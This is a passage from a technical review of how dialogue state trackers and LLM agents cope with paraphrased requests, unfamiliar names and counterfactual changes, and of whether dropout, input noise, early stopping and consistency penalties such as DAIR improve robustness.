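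Kim and colleagues attribute this to the agent's limited view. An agent told to fetch a novel may see a book, but it can't rule out an object labelled "novel" in an unopened drawer. Their remedy, BINDIntent, finds the label seen so far that best matches the user's word and estimates the probability that it will still be the best match once the agent has searched everywhere. If that probability is high enough, BINDIntent replaces the user's word with the label before passing on the instruction. Without further training, this raised GiGPO-7B's success rate on all the reworded instructions from 61.8% to 77.4%.

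Some of the paraphrases are inexact. A novel is only one kind of book, and a user who asks "is the book in the sidetable yet?" may want an answer rather than an action. The overall drops therefore include some cases where the model failed to guess what the user meant. Their size also depends on how many of the 29 types use synonyms.

In this test, the agent has to recognise that a new name refers to something familiar. This is the opposite of the unseen-name tests, where a tracker had to copy the new name, but a real system has to do both.

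### Changing the request while keeping the wording

*Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) comes closer to a clean counterfactual test than CoCo did. It covers eight language models on conversations from MultiWOZ and the Schema-Guided dataset. In one experiment, pairs of conversations derived from MultiWOZ contain the same two candidate values and differ only in a final cue that determines which one applies. For example, a visitor might mention tables for two and for three in both conversations, then choose two in one and three in the other.

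A pair counts as correct only if the model chooses the right value in both versions. The share of correct pairs ranged from 2.7% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 72.1% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Choosing at random would get 25% of pairs right, so Qwen must usually have favoured the same value whatever the cue. Almost all the wording stays the same between versions, so unfamiliar phrasing can't explain these failures. These scores aren't directly comparable with CoCo scores, which cover the whole belief state.

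Dokme and Heck also examined why a replaced value can persist. They measured how strongly a model preferred one value over the other:

preference = log P(value 1) − log P(value 2)

They then stopped the model from using the user's mention of value 1. This lowered the preference by an average of 14.66 when value 1 still applied and 6.31 when the user had since replaced it, so the old mention had less influence after the change but still mattered. Four turns after a change, four of the eight models depended more on the old mention than on the new one, and the other four showed no clear difference.

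A language model may act incorrectly even when it has an accurate record of the request. Older systems used ordinary database code to act on the belief state, but a language model has to do this itself. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) tested Qwen3-235B on projects whose steps the user could cancel or ask to repeat. Without reasoning at each turn, the model completed 38% of projects correctly from the conversation alone and 55% with an accurate checklist. Success rose to 84% when a separate program gave it instructions at each turn, and to 98% when the program also blocked actions that broke the rules. These differences were smaller when the model could reason at each turn.

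The multi-user test in *Beyond Single-User Dialogue* was milder because it added a speaker without changing the original request. Joint goal accuracy, averaged over five domains, fell by 3.5 points from 57.8% for GPT-4o and by 3.3 points from 62.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of the five models tested, all from 2024, Llama 3.1-8B lost the least, at 1.1 points, but it started at only 28.0%. The models were therefore somewhat sensitive to surrounding text, but the test didn't cover paraphrasing.

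### The developer's wording

Models that read descriptions of slots or tools can also be sensitive to how the developer words them. The SGD-X benchmark rewords each description in the Schema-Guided dataset five ways, and both trackers in the original evaluation lost accuracy on the reworded versions. Adding back-translated descriptions to the training data reduced the loss, and other researchers have tried replacing descriptions with a short labelled conversation. Among newer models, Zhou and colleagues found that neutral rewording of tool descriptions had little effect. But Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, found that some edits to a description could drastically increase how often models chose that tool. A developer may also change a tool's interface after release without changing what the tool does. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents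 Under Interface Drift* (2026) tests a small repair layer for such changes that leaves the model itself unchanged. It also cites evidence that rewriting tool descriptions can make agents substantially more reliable, especially when they have many tools to choose from.

### Do larger models do better?

Several results suggest that larger models are less sensitive to wording. Accuracy on Dokme and Heck's counterfactual pairs improved with size. The largest model in Kim and colleagues' test lost the smallest share of its successes, and Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor's 8-billion-parameter model lost the most. But the paraphrase losses in *AgentRobustBench* show no clear trend with size. Qwen3 lost 0.5 points at 8 billion parameters, 2.0 at 14 billion and 0.5 at 32 billion, while o4-mini, the only closed model in the study, lost the most, at 8.5 points.

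General question answering is a different task, but it offers a broader comparison. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 mostly small or older models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with five paraphrases of each question. On average, models changed their answer at least once across the six wordings for 15% to 30% of questions. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were also more consistent (correlation 0.79). Among smaller models, the correlation was −0.51, partly because some weak models gave the same wrong answer however the question was worded.

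The strongest current systems are probably less sensitive to wording than most of the models above, but none of these rewording tests included them. Even a larger, better model can still lose points for a sensible answer, such as "Miami, FL", if the answer key rejects it.

### Had the models already seen the tests?

MultiWOZ has been public since 2018, so a language model may have seen its test conversations and labels during training. This problem, known as *contamination*, can affect any public test set. A model that had memorised the original answers would score too well on the original wording. Rewording the requests could remove some of that advantage and make the model look more sensitive to wording than it would be on new requests.

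Lunardi and colleagues looked for signs of contamination by comparing older and newer benchmarks. More models tended to lose accuracy after paraphrasing on the older ones, as would be expected if contamination were the cause. But the correlation with release date was weak (−0.33), based on only six benchmarks and not statistically significant. They present contamination as a conjecture.

Generating new problems is a more direct precaution against memorised answers. Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (*Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, 2026) created travel problems from an adapted MultiWOZ database, such as finding the last train to arrive before sunset. They gave each problem to eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, both on its own and inside a booking conversation. The models did substantially worse in the conversation, and the researchers traced much of the gap to its multiple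 turns. Since both versions used the same new problem, memory of published answers is an unlikely explanation. The result suggests that tests of isolated requests may overstate how well a model does in a full conversation, though the study did not test paraphrases.

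## Do dropout, input noise and early stopping help?

Hiding slot values during training makes trackers better at finding unfamiliar names, sometimes by a wide margin. Ordinary dropout and other noise recover at most a few points on reworded requests, and less when the model starts from a pretrained encoder such as BERT. Early stopping, as developers usually apply it, does little for robustness because the score they monitor can keep rising after robustness has levelled off.

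### Ordinary dropout and reworded requests

Several trackers did badly on altered requests despite regularisation. In *Know Thy Strengths*, Cho and colleagues tested TripPy, which had 30% dropout, using the version that scored best on the development set. It was right on 62.3% of the original turns, but it got only 36.2% of turns right both before and after paraphrasing.

*Weight decay* pulls a network's weights slightly towards zero at every training step, which discourages large weights. Heck and colleagues combined it with 30% dropout in TripPy-R, their 2022 successor to TripPy. TripPy-R still lost about 26 points on Qian and colleagues' test with unfamiliar names.

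The same trackers might have done even worse without dropout, so these failures don't show that it is useless. A fair test trains the same model with and without dropout. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) came close to this for paraphrases in *Towards Robust and Generalizable Training*. They trained models on 61,119 ordinary MultiWOZ utterances to tag the words that give each slot's value in a single utterance, with no belief state to maintain. The test utterances came from RADDLE, an earlier benchmark for which crowd workers had varied MultiWOZ requests in several ways, including paraphrasing them, making them wordier or shorter, and adding typos. LAUG's paraphrases, by contrast, came from a language model.

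The team compared an LSTM that used fixed word vectors with one that used BERT's. They trained on each sentence and a noisy copy of it. For dropout, they set random elements of the word vectors to zero. They also tried erasing whole word vectors, shifting the vectors in the direction that most increased the model's error (adversarial noise), deleting random words and changing random characters. The table gives F1 averaged over three runs.

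| Noise in training | LSTM, paraphrases | LSTM, typos | BERT, paraphrases | BERT, typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1 | 64.3 | 90.4 | 67.6 |
| Dropout | 90.0 | 66.4 | 90.8* | 68.8* |
| Erased word vectors | 90.1 | 70.9 | 90.5* | 70.9* |
| Adversarial noise | 90.6 | 67.9 | 90.3 | 68.9 |
| Deleted words | 89.3 | 65.4 | 90.0 | 68.5 |
| Changed characters | 87.8 | 76.3 | 89.9 | 78.0 |

\* These models also had a consistency penalty.

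The LSTM scored 95.8 on ordinary requests, so rewording lowered its score by 7.7 points, and dropout recovered about a quarter of that loss. With BERT, the gain was only 0.4 points, and the consistency penalty may have produced some of it. The published averages include no measure of variation between runs, so a difference this small could be chance. The study also has no comparison model trained on a second, unaltered copy of each sentence, which would show how much of the LSTM's gain came from the noise itself.

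BERT benefited less, and the team suggests this may be because noise makes its internal representations less stable. Rewording had also hurt BERT's performance less to begin with, perhaps because pretraining had already exposed it to varied language.

Input noise seems to help most with the kind of error it imitates. Changing characters in the training data raised scores on typos by more than 10 points for both models, but slightly lowered their scores on paraphrases. Imitating a style of speech is harder. Inserting random words in training lowered the LSTM's score on wordy requests from 82.2 to 81.9, probably because people don't add words at random.

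### Hiding the value so that the model learns from its context

*Slot value dropout* is meant to keep a model from relying on memorised names. Xu and Sarikaya (2014), in *Targeted Feature Dropout for Robust Slot Filling in Natural Language Understanding*, developed it for conditional random fields, an older type of model that tags words by adding up the weights of many clues. In "flights to Boston", the clues include the word "Boston" and the word before it, "to". Their training method changed the weights only when the model made a mistake. Once "Boston" was enough to produce the right tag, the model stopped learning from "to", so it had learned little that would help it tag a new city.

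As a remedy, they switched off, with some probability, every clue that depended on the value itself during training, so that the model had to recognise the slot from the surrounding words. All the clues were available at test time.

In ATIS, a collection of air travel queries whose test set contains no new cities, replacing the city names with an unknown-word marker lowered F1 for the destination from 96.98 to 80.66. Slot value dropout brought it back to around 94. Ordinary dropout, which switched off all input features with equal probability, helped much less, and only at high rates, so the benefit depends greatly on what is dropped.

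A list of known names can be an even stronger shortcut. In an experiment on weather queries, Xu and Sarikaya gave the model a further clue, which was whether a word appeared in a dictionary of locations. They varied how much of the dataset the dictionary covered and compared F1 with and without slot value dropout at a rate of 25%:

| Dictionary coverage | Unseen locations, no dropout | Unseen locations, dropout | Original test, no dropout | Original test, dropout |
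|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.4 | 95.9 | 96.7 | 96.4 |
| 50% | 89.4 | 95.0 | 96.5 | 96.8 |
| 100% | 1.3 | 94.9 | 98.8 | 97.2 |

With a complete dictionary, the model learned to rely on it so heavily that it almost never recognised locations missing from the dictionary. Slot value dropout fixed this but lowered the score on the original test by 1.6 points.

Xu and Hu (2018), in *An End-to-end Approach for Handling Unknown Slot Values in Dialogue State Tracking*, adapted the method to a neural tracker that points to the start and end of a value in the conversation. They used DSTC2, a set of telephone conversations about finding restaurants. To create unknown values, they chose 26 of the 74 food types and removed every training example whose correct answer was one of these.

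With 50% ordinary dropout, the tracker got only 11.6% of the unknown foods right. When Xu and Hu also set the word vectors of food values to zero with a probability of 5%, accuracy on unknown foods rose to 34.4%, and accuracy on familiar foods changed little. "Italian" occurs almost 500 times in the original training data, so a 5% rate hides it only about 25 times.

The tracker still missed about two-thirds of the unknown foods. The method did much better on bAbI, a set of simulated conversations with very regular wording. There, a rate of 10% raised accuracy on unknown locations from 74.7% to 99.6%. A model that relies on context does best when everyone phrases requests the same way. DSTC2 has more varied wording and speech recognition errors that can garble the value.

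In *BERT-DST*, Chao and Lane (2019) added slot value dropout to a BERT-based tracker that already used 30% ordinary dropout and early stopping. Slot value dropout replaces words in the slot values with a placeholder for an unknown word. On Sim-M, a small dataset about movie tickets in which no film title in the test set appears in the training set, joint goal accuracy rose from 72.3% to 80.1%. On Sim-R, a similar dataset about restaurants, it rose only from 88.6% to 89.6%.

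Later trackers gained less consistently. Heck and colleagues found that slot value dropout helped on Sim-M but not on Sim-R, MultiWOZ 2.1 or WOZ 2.0, a small restaurant dataset. *How to Tame Your Data* (Summerville, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) reported that its tracker still overfit with a dropout rate of 10%, scoring 71.1% on Sim-M and 84.5% on Sim-R. When the team replaced half of the values in the problem slots with real film titles, restaurant names and place names, the scores rose to 84.2% and 92.5%.

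That experiment changed both the rate and the replacement, so it doesn't show whether real names work better than a placeholder at the same rate. The method is also as much data augmentation as regularisation, because the names came from outside lists.

### How TripPy-R adds noise

TripPy-R also puts real words in place of values, but it takes them from the vocabulary of its own language encoder, so developers don't need to collect lists of names. Heck and colleagues call this *token noising*. A token is a word or part of a word. During training, the method works as follows:

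1. Find the tokens that make up a slot value in the conversation.
2. Replace each one with a probability of 10% on MultiWOZ, or 30% on the smaller datasets.
3. Draw the replacement at random from the most common fifth of the encoder's vocabulary, because the rarest tokens tend to be nonsense.
4. Train the tracker to treat whatever is now in that position as the value.

If the replacements are independent, a two-token name in MultiWOZ stays intact 81% of the time (0.9²), so the tracker still trains on many real names. Heck and colleagues prefer random words to a placeholder for two reasons. First, the placeholder never appears in real use, so training on it creates a mismatch. Second, replacing different values with the same placeholder can produce identical sentences, while random words add variety.

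*History dropout* removes part of the earlier conversation at a randomly chosen cut-off, with the same probabilities as token noising. It discourages the tracker from learning cross-turn patterns that hold only in the training data. Without it, the tracker might learn, for example, that people who ask for cheap restaurants usually book for two.

Here is how each method could alter the final turn of the restaurant booking, when the visitor remembers a third guest:

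| Method | Latest utterance | Earlier turns | What the tracker should mark as the party size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Can we make it a table for three?" | all three | "three" |
| Slot value dropout | "Can we make it a table for (unknown word)?" | all three | the placeholder |
| Token noising | "Can we make it a table for river?" | all three | "river" |
| History dropout | "Can we make it a table for three?" | only the taxi request | "three" |

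Token noising can turn a request into "a table for river", which makes no sense, but the words "a table for" still show where the party size belongs. On Sim-M, TripPy-R without token noising often recorded the film title "last christmas" as the date of the visit. With noising, the tracker relied more on the surrounding words, and the error effectively disappeared.

### How much did each kind of noise contribute?

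Heck and colleagues removed parts of TripPy-R and retrained it. The table gives each version's joint goal accuracy, averaged over ten runs on the small datasets and three on MultiWOZ, with the standard deviation between runs after the ± sign.

| Version | Sim-M (%) | Sim-R (%) | WOZ 2.0 (%) | MultiWOZ 2.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TripPy | 88.7 ± 2.7 | 90.4 ± 1.0 | 92.3 ± 0.6 | 55.3 ± 0.9 |
| TripPy-R, complete | 95.6 ± 1.0 | 92.3 ± 2.7 | 91.5 ± 0.6 | 56.0 ± 0.3 |
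| Without history dropout | 95.4 ± 0.5 | 93.2 ± 0.9 | 91.6 ± 1.0 | 55.5 ± 0.6 |
| Without token noising | 88.6 ± 3.6 | 92.7 ± 1.2 | 91.3 ± 0.7 | 54.8 ± 0.4 |
| Without joint components | 87.2 ± 3.9 | 90.8 ± 0.9 | 91.7 ± 0.6 | 54.9 ± 0.3 |

Heck and colleagues don't say whether each of the last three rows removes only one feature or also those named in the rows above it. The removals are probably cumulative. The paper describes the joint components, which are parts of the network that all slots share, as having a marginal effect on accuracy. On Sim-M, the version without them scored 1.4 points below the version without token noising, which fits that description better than the 8.4-point gap between it and the complete tracker.

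On that reading, token noising raised accuracy on Sim-M by 6.8 points (from 88.6 to 95.4), far more than the variation between runs would explain. On MultiWOZ, token noising raised accuracy by 0.7 points and history dropout by 0.5, but with only three runs of each version, either difference could be chance. Removing both lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, about four times the standard error of that difference, so together they probably helped a little.

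The other datasets showed no clear benefit. Scores on WOZ 2.0 barely moved, which makes sense because its training and test data use the same limited set of values, so a tracker can memorise them without losing accuracy. The Sim-R rows show a gain of at most half a point from token noising, although Heck and colleagues say it improved accuracy considerably on both Sim-M and Sim-R. The complete tracker scored lower on Sim-R than the version without history dropout, but its results varied too much between runs to show that history dropout did harm.

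History dropout had a clearer effect when Heck and colleagues trained trackers with the earlier conversation and then withheld it during testing. On the three small datasets, trackers trained with history dropout performed considerably better in this test. Results without history dropout were also unstable. On Sim-R, some training runs lost no accuracy when the history was withheld, while the worst lost 39.4% of its accuracy.

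On MultiWOZ, however, accuracy fell equally with and without history dropout. MultiWOZ conversations are longer and cover several domains, so the latest turn often doesn't contain enough information. For example, if the turn in which the user chose a hotel is missing, a tracker can't recover that choice, regardless of how much noise it was trained with. The test also closely resembles the training noise, since both remove earlier turns. It shows that history dropout can reduce dependence on the history in simple conversations, but not whether it helps when users word those earlier turns differently.

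### Unfamiliar names, and two missing tests

Heck and colleagues also ran TripPy-R on the two MultiWOZ test sets with values from outside the dataset. They made one themselves, and Qian and colleagues made the other, which mixes up types of name.

| Tracker | Heck and colleagues' set (%) | Qian and colleagues' set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TripPy | 40.1 ± 1.9 | 29.2 ± 1.9 |
| TripPy-R | 42.2 ± 0.8 | 29.7 ± 0.7 |
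| TripPy-R with masking | 43.0 ± 1.5 | 36.0 ± 1.6 |

Without masking, TripPy-R gained 2.1 points over TripPy on the first set and almost nothing on the second. Even these differences don't isolate the effect of the noise, because TripPy-R also has a newer encoder, shared components and an optional step that compares an extracted value with a list of candidates. Heck and colleagues didn't publish scores on these sets for TripPy-R without token noising or history dropout.

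The result on the second set is most disappointing for token noising. If replacing values with random words had made the slot gate less sensitive to the type of name, the tracker should have done better when restaurants were changed to train stops. The low replacement rate on MultiWOZ may be one reason it didn't, since at 10% most station names in training still look like station names.

*Masking* hides the values that the system has mentioned. If the system says "I can recommend Lantern House", the tracker receives a placeholder instead of the name, so a misleading name can't affect the slot gate. The tracker can still fill the slot by copying the name from its record of the system's offers. Masking added 6.3 points on Qian and colleagues' set, well beyond the variation between runs, and hardly changed accuracy on the ordinary test.

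Unlike dropout, which hides information at random, this method can consistently hide the values the system has just offered, because the system always has a record of them. The original TripPy also masked values, but only in earlier system utterances, and Heck and colleagues (2020) saw no clear benefit on the ordinary test. TripPy-R can also mask values in the most recent system utterance. Even with masking, it scored 20 points lower than it did with the original names.

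None of TripPy-R's published experiments used paraphrases or CoCo's counterfactual conversations. Jacqmin and colleagues fairly describe it as an attempt to address the failures such tests had exposed, but their description is not evidence that it succeeded.

There are also reasons to doubt that TripPy-R's gains would carry over to paraphrased and counterfactual requests. Token noising changes the slot value but not the words around it, so it teaches the tracker to depend on phrases like "a table for", which a paraphrase changes. In CoCo's tests, the noise might help with unfamiliar hotel names, but it can't supply slot combinations that the training data lacks. Running TripPy-R on both kinds of altered conversation, with each source of noise switched on and off, could settle this.

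### Why early stopping can choose the wrong checkpoint

Developers usually save copies of a model, called *checkpoints*, during training. With early stopping, they keep the one with the best development score. TripPy-R's training on MultiWOZ could run for up to 20 epochs (passes through the training data) but would end sooner if joint goal accuracy on the development set did not improve for four epochs.

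Early stopping is less reliable when the development set comes from the same collection as the training data, because a model that memorises common names will keep doing well on it. Cho and colleagues ran their CheckDST tests on checkpoints from a quarter of an epoch to ten epochs. In both TripPy and BART-DST, accuracy continued to rise after the second epoch on the original test and on turns where the user refers back to an earlier value. Most of the improvement on paraphrases, disfluent speech and unseen names came within the first few epochs, after which those scores levelled off or fell.

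To see what had gone wrong, the team looked at 100 predictions for each model on the test with scrambled names, choosing cases that the most robust early checkpoint had got right and the final checkpoint had got wrong.

| Kind of tracker | What the final checkpoint did | Example with the restaurant name "osdi jkal" |
|---|---|---|
| Copying (TripPy, ConvBERT-DG) | left the slot empty in more than 80% of cases | recorded no restaurant name |
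| Generating (such as BART-DST) | left the slot empty in about 60% of cases and wrote a wrong value in about 40% | wrote "osjkal" |

The copying trackers mostly gave empty answers for unfamiliar names. The generating trackers often did the same, and in other cases copied only part of the name. The paper also describes empty answers as the generating trackers' less common failure, which contradicts its own percentages.

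These examples show how the later checkpoints failed, but not how often, because the team selected cases where a right answer had become wrong. Some decline is also expected when comparing later checkpoints with the highest-scoring early one, because that early peak may be partly luck. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since two quite different trackers both showed it.

Stopping earlier could therefore make a tracker more robust, but it would also cost some accuracy on familiar requests. Suppose an early checkpoint gets 57% of ordinary turns and 22% of turns with unfamiliar names right, while a later one gets 60% and 16%. If s is the share of turns with unfamiliar names, their overall accuracies are:

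early checkpoint = 57 − 35s

late checkpoint = 60 − 44s

The earlier checkpoint is better only if s is more than one-third. The later checkpoint would probably be the right choice for a service in the city where the developers collected their training data, and the earlier one for a service expanding to a new city, where nearly every restaurant and station is unfamiliar.

To make that choice, developers need a development set that includes reworded requests and new names as well as ordinary conversations. They also need to keep its alterations separate from those in the final test, or they will pick the checkpoint that suits that test. Cho and colleagues ran the checkpoints on the test sets, so their study shows the problem with the usual rule but doesn't measure how much a better rule would help.

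## Does penalising inconsistent answers help?

A consistency penalty can make a model more robust, but most of the improvement usually comes from the altered examples that the penalty needs. Adding a penalty to training that already used altered examples improved results by about 1 point on difficult paraphrases in one experiment and about 3 points on unfamiliar names in another. A penalty that pushes a tracker towards identical answers does harm when the right answers differ.

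### Which answers should agree?

Training with a consistency penalty usually minimises a quantity of this form:

total loss = ½ × (task loss on the original + task loss on the altered version) + λ × (difference between the two)

The task loss pulls each answer towards its label. Most methods use *output matching*, in which the penalty does not use the labels but compares the probabilities the model gives to each possible answer.

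Output matching suits paraphrases, because the right answer stays the same, but it works against the task loss on counterfactuals.

Suppose the original request is "A table for two at 18:00, please" and the altered one is "A table for five at 18:00, please". To keep the sums simple, let "two" and "five" be the only options, and let the tracker give the right one a probability of p in both cases. If the penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities, then:

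total loss = −ln p + λ × 2(2p − 1)²

| Probability of the right answer, p | Task loss | Penalty | Total loss, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.28 | 1.39 |

Without the penalty, training would push p towards 1. With the penalty, the total loss is lowest when p is about 0.60 for λ = 1 and about 0.51 for λ = 10. The penalty therefore trains the tracker to split its probability between two and five, even though the user has clearly said which.

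### Pairing reworded requests

Einolghozati and colleagues tested output matching on their weather and alarm requests using *logit pairing*, a method from image recognition. Logits are the raw scores a network gives each option before converting the scores into probabilities. The penalty is the mean squared difference between the logits of two sentences, for the intent and for each slot.

They tried two ways of choosing the pairs:

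- **Same-label pairing** uses ordinary training sentences with the same intent and slots, such as "What's the high today in Sydney" and "What's the high in Portland today". The team had first paired sentences at random, as the image researchers did, and got very poor results.
- **Paraphrase pairing** matches each sentence with its back-translations, and the back-translations with one another.

Paraphrase pairing needs to know where the slots are in each paraphrase, so the team had a model tag them automatically.

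As an alternative, the team tried data augmentation, adding up to five back-translations of each sentence to the training data. They copied the intent from the original sentence and again tagged the slots automatically. Each back-translation counted a tenth as much as an original sentence.

The table gives the percentage of requests for which the model got the intent and every slot right. The four paraphrase sets contain sentences that led the original model to choose a different intent. The team made three by back-translation (Czech A with a public translation system, the others with Facebook's own) and one with the noisy autoencoder.

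| Training | Ordinary test | Czech A | Czech B | Spanish | Autoencoder | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87.1 | 28.4 | 34.2 | 21.4 | 32.8 | 29.2 |
| Vote of five copies | 88.2 | 31.8 | 34.0 | 23.7 | 35.4 | 31.2 |
| Augmentation, Spanish | 86.8 | 36.0 | 41.4 | 41.5 | 37.5 | 39.1 |
| Augmentation, Czech | 86.8 | 37.0 | 50.7 | 32.0 | 36.5 | 39.0 |
| Augmentation, both | 86.4 | 37.1 | 47.4 | 40.8 | 36.0 | 40.3 |
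| Same-label pairing | 84.9 | 26.5 | 21.3 | 21.1 | 32.3 | 25.3 |
| Paraphrase pairing, Spanish | 84.7 | 36.4 | 35.5 | 45.3 | 31.7 | 37.2 |
| Paraphrase pairing and augmentation, Spanish | 83.8 | 39.4 | 39.5 | 41.6 | 32.8 | 38.3 |
| Paraphrase pairing and augmentation, both | 83.6 | 41.4 | 48.5 | 42.5 | 32.6 | 41.3 |
| Both kinds of pairing and augmentation, both | 82.9 | 39.0 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 38.7 | 40.7 |

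Same-label pairing lowered every score, which surprised the team. They suggest it stopped the model from using weak but often helpful clues. They also trained this model for longer and at a lower learning rate, so the penalty may not explain the whole drop.

Paraphrase pairing worked much better. With Spanish back-translations, it raised the average score on the paraphrase sets by 8 points without training the model directly on the paraphrases' labels. But simply adding the back-translations to the training data raised the average by almost 10 points, and it lowered the score on the ordinary test by only 0.3 points, compared with 2.4 for pairing.

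Using both methods with both languages gave the highest average, 41.3%. This was 1.0 point more than augmentation alone, but the score on the ordinary test was 2.8 points lower. If s is the share of users' requests that are as difficult as the paraphrase sets, adding the penalty is worthwhile only if:

1.0 × s > 2.8 × (1 − s), or s > 74%

Einolghozati and colleagues expected such requests to be rare. By the same calculation, augmentation alone improves on the original model once about 6% of requests are that difficult.

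Even the 1-point gain isn't consistent across the table. With Spanish alone, adding the penalty to augmentation lowered the average from 39.1% to 38.3%. With both languages, it raised the scores on all three back-translated sets but lowered the autoencoder score from 36.0% to 32.6%, slightly below the original model's. The penalty seems to have made the model treat back-translations alike without making it more robust to another kind of rewording. Also adding same-label pairing raised the autoencoder score to 38.7%, the highest in the table, but lowered both Czech scores and the ordinary score.

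### When the test targets one model

The team selected the paraphrase sets against the original model, so a different model would avoid some of the original's errors by luck, even if it were no more robust. The vote of five copies with no robustness training gained 2 points, which gives a rough idea of the size of this effect.

Augmentation gained 11.1 points, far too much for this effect to explain. Comparing augmentation with and without the penalty is also fairer than comparing either with the original model, because the team used neither version to choose the test sentences. But a 1-point difference could be due to chance, and the paper gives only one score for each method. Retraining the original model several times and scoring each copy would have shown how much the results vary.

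### Matching losses instead of answers

For counterfactuals, a better penalty compares how wrong the two answers are. Huang, Halbe and colleagues (2021) propose one called DAIR in *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency*. It penalises differences between the model's losses on the two requests, where the loss is typically −ln(probability of the correct answer). The losses are equal if the tracker is as sure of "two" when the user says two as it is of "five" when the user says five, so it can get both right without incurring a penalty.

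The simplest version would penalise the absolute difference between the losses, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂. But an untrained model can make the losses equal by doing equally badly on everything. In the team's experiments with handwritten digits, a strong penalty of this kind sometimes left the model no better than guessing. DAIR takes square roots first:

DAIR loss = ½ℓ₁ + ½ℓ₂ + λ(√ℓ₁ − √ℓ₂)²

To see what the square roots do, note that ℓ₁ − ℓ₂ = (√ℓ₁ − √ℓ₂)(√ℓ₁ + √ℓ₂). The penalty without its weight can therefore be rewritten as:

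(√ℓ₁ − √ℓ₂)² = |ℓ₁ − ℓ₂| × |√ℓ₁ − √ℓ₂| ÷ (√ℓ₁ + √ℓ₂)

This is the absolute difference multiplied by a fraction between 0 and 1. The fraction is close to 1 when one loss is almost zero and the other isn't, and close to 0 when both losses are large and similar. Here are two pairs of losses with the same difference:

| | Late in training | Early in training |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | 0.04 and 0.64 | 4.0 and 4.6 |
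| Probabilities of the correct answers | 96% and 53% | 1.8% and 1.0% |
| Absolute difference | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Square roots | 0.2 and 0.8 | 2.0 and 2.145 |
| DAIR penalty | 0.36 | 0.021 |
| DAIR loss, λ = 0.5 | 0.52 | 4.31 |

The penalty is about 17 times larger in the first case. Early in training, the model therefore mainly learns to find the right answers. The penalty matters more once the model does well on the original examples but not on their altered versions.

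DAIR's total loss can still fall when a model gets worse on the original request. If the loss on that request rises from 0.04 to 0.09, the penalty falls from 0.36 to 0.25 and the total from 0.52 to 0.49, even though the probability of the correct answer has dropped from 96% to 91%. The lowest possible total is zero, when the model is certain of both correct answers. But a model that can't achieve this may lose some accuracy on familiar requests in exchange for more even results.

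### DAIR on MultiWOZ

Huang and colleagues tested DAIR on a BART-based version of SimpleTOD, using MultiWOZ 2.2. They made a second copy of each training conversation with scrambled names, turning "warkworth house" into "easrtokow hhrwu" in both the conversation and the label. For testing, they used Qian and colleagues' altered conversations, where the same hotel might become "clarion inn & suites atlanta downtown". Neither the replacement names nor their scrambled forms appeared in the training conversations.

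The experiment compared four kinds of training. The output-matching version penalised the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the model's output probabilities for the original and altered versions. For DAIR, a search over eight values gave λ = 0.5. The last column gives the share of turns the model got right in the original that it also got right in the altered version.

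| Training | Original names, joint goal accuracy (%) | New names, joint goal accuracy (%) | Right answers that stayed right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversations only | 54.83 | 48.44 | 82.06 |
| Scrambled names added | 59.15 | 53.11 | 83.54 |
| Scrambled names and output matching | 51.24 | 40.53 | 82.98 |
| Scrambled names and DAIR | 59.98 | 56.09 | 89.02 |

Adding scrambled names accounts for about three-fifths of the improvement on new names (4.67 of 7.65 points). DAIR accounts for the other 2.98 points, calculated from the published scores, and for most of the increase in consistency.

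Output matching did worse than augmentation alone, as the two-and-five example would suggest. With the same scrambled conversations, it scored 7.9 points lower on the original names and 12.6 points lower on the new ones. The paper doesn't give the penalty's weight. A weight of zero would make the method the same as augmentation alone, so a small enough weight should have avoided most of the drop.

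One figure in the output-matching row must be wrong or refer to a different test. If 82.98% of the tracker's right answers had stayed right with the new names, it would have been right on both versions of 42.5% of turns. That is impossible if it was right on only 40.53% of the turns with new names.

When trained only on the original conversations, SimpleTOD lost 6.4 points on the new names, far less than the 29 points an earlier tracker, Qian and colleagues' BART model, lost on their test. The reason for the gap is unclear. The results don't include any measure of variation between training runs, so DAIR's 0.8-point gain on the original names could be chance. Its gain on new names is more convincing, but the experiment didn't test paraphrases or requests for different slots.

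### Penalties that don't involve rewording

Some trackers are trained with a consistency penalty but no paraphrases. In *Improving Limited Labeled Dialogue State Tracking with Self-Supervision*, Wu, Hoi and Xiong (2020) made four copies of each conversation, with 20% to 50% of the input words hidden at random. They penalised the tracker TRADE when its slot gate or its attention to the conversation differed from the average across the original and its copies. They compared these rather than the generated values, which are often poor when a tracker has little training data.

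The penalty helped most when labels were scarce. With 1% of the labelled conversations, it raised joint goal accuracy from 9.70% to 14.22%. With 25%, accuracy hardly changed (41.41% without the penalty and 41.38% with it). Wu and colleagues used the ordinary MultiWOZ test, so these scores don't show whether the tracker became more robust to users' wording. Hiding words also differs from paraphrasing because it can remove the only word giving the price range, which leaves the tracker with no sound basis for the same answer.

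*R-Drop* runs the same input through the network twice, with dropout switching off different parts each time, and penalises the KL divergence between the two outputs, so it needs no altered text. *UBARv2* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2022) applies it to a system that tracks the request and generates the replies. It also adds *R-Mask*, which hides a few words of the belief state at different positions in the two runs. The aim was to make the system more robust to its own earlier mistakes, since in real use its input includes belief states it generated.

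They scored the system with:

combined score = ½ × (inform + success) + BLEU

R-Drop raised the combined score on MultiWOZ from 93.8 to 100.3. R-Mask, together with training on some of the system's own belief states, raised it to 101.6. The score combines inform (whether the system offers a suitable place or service), success (whether it gives all the details requested) and BLEU (how closely its replies match the reference replies). These are substantial gains in ordinary performance, but Yang and colleagues didn't test reworded requests, and R-Mask alters the belief state but not the user's words.

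### Consistency training for language models

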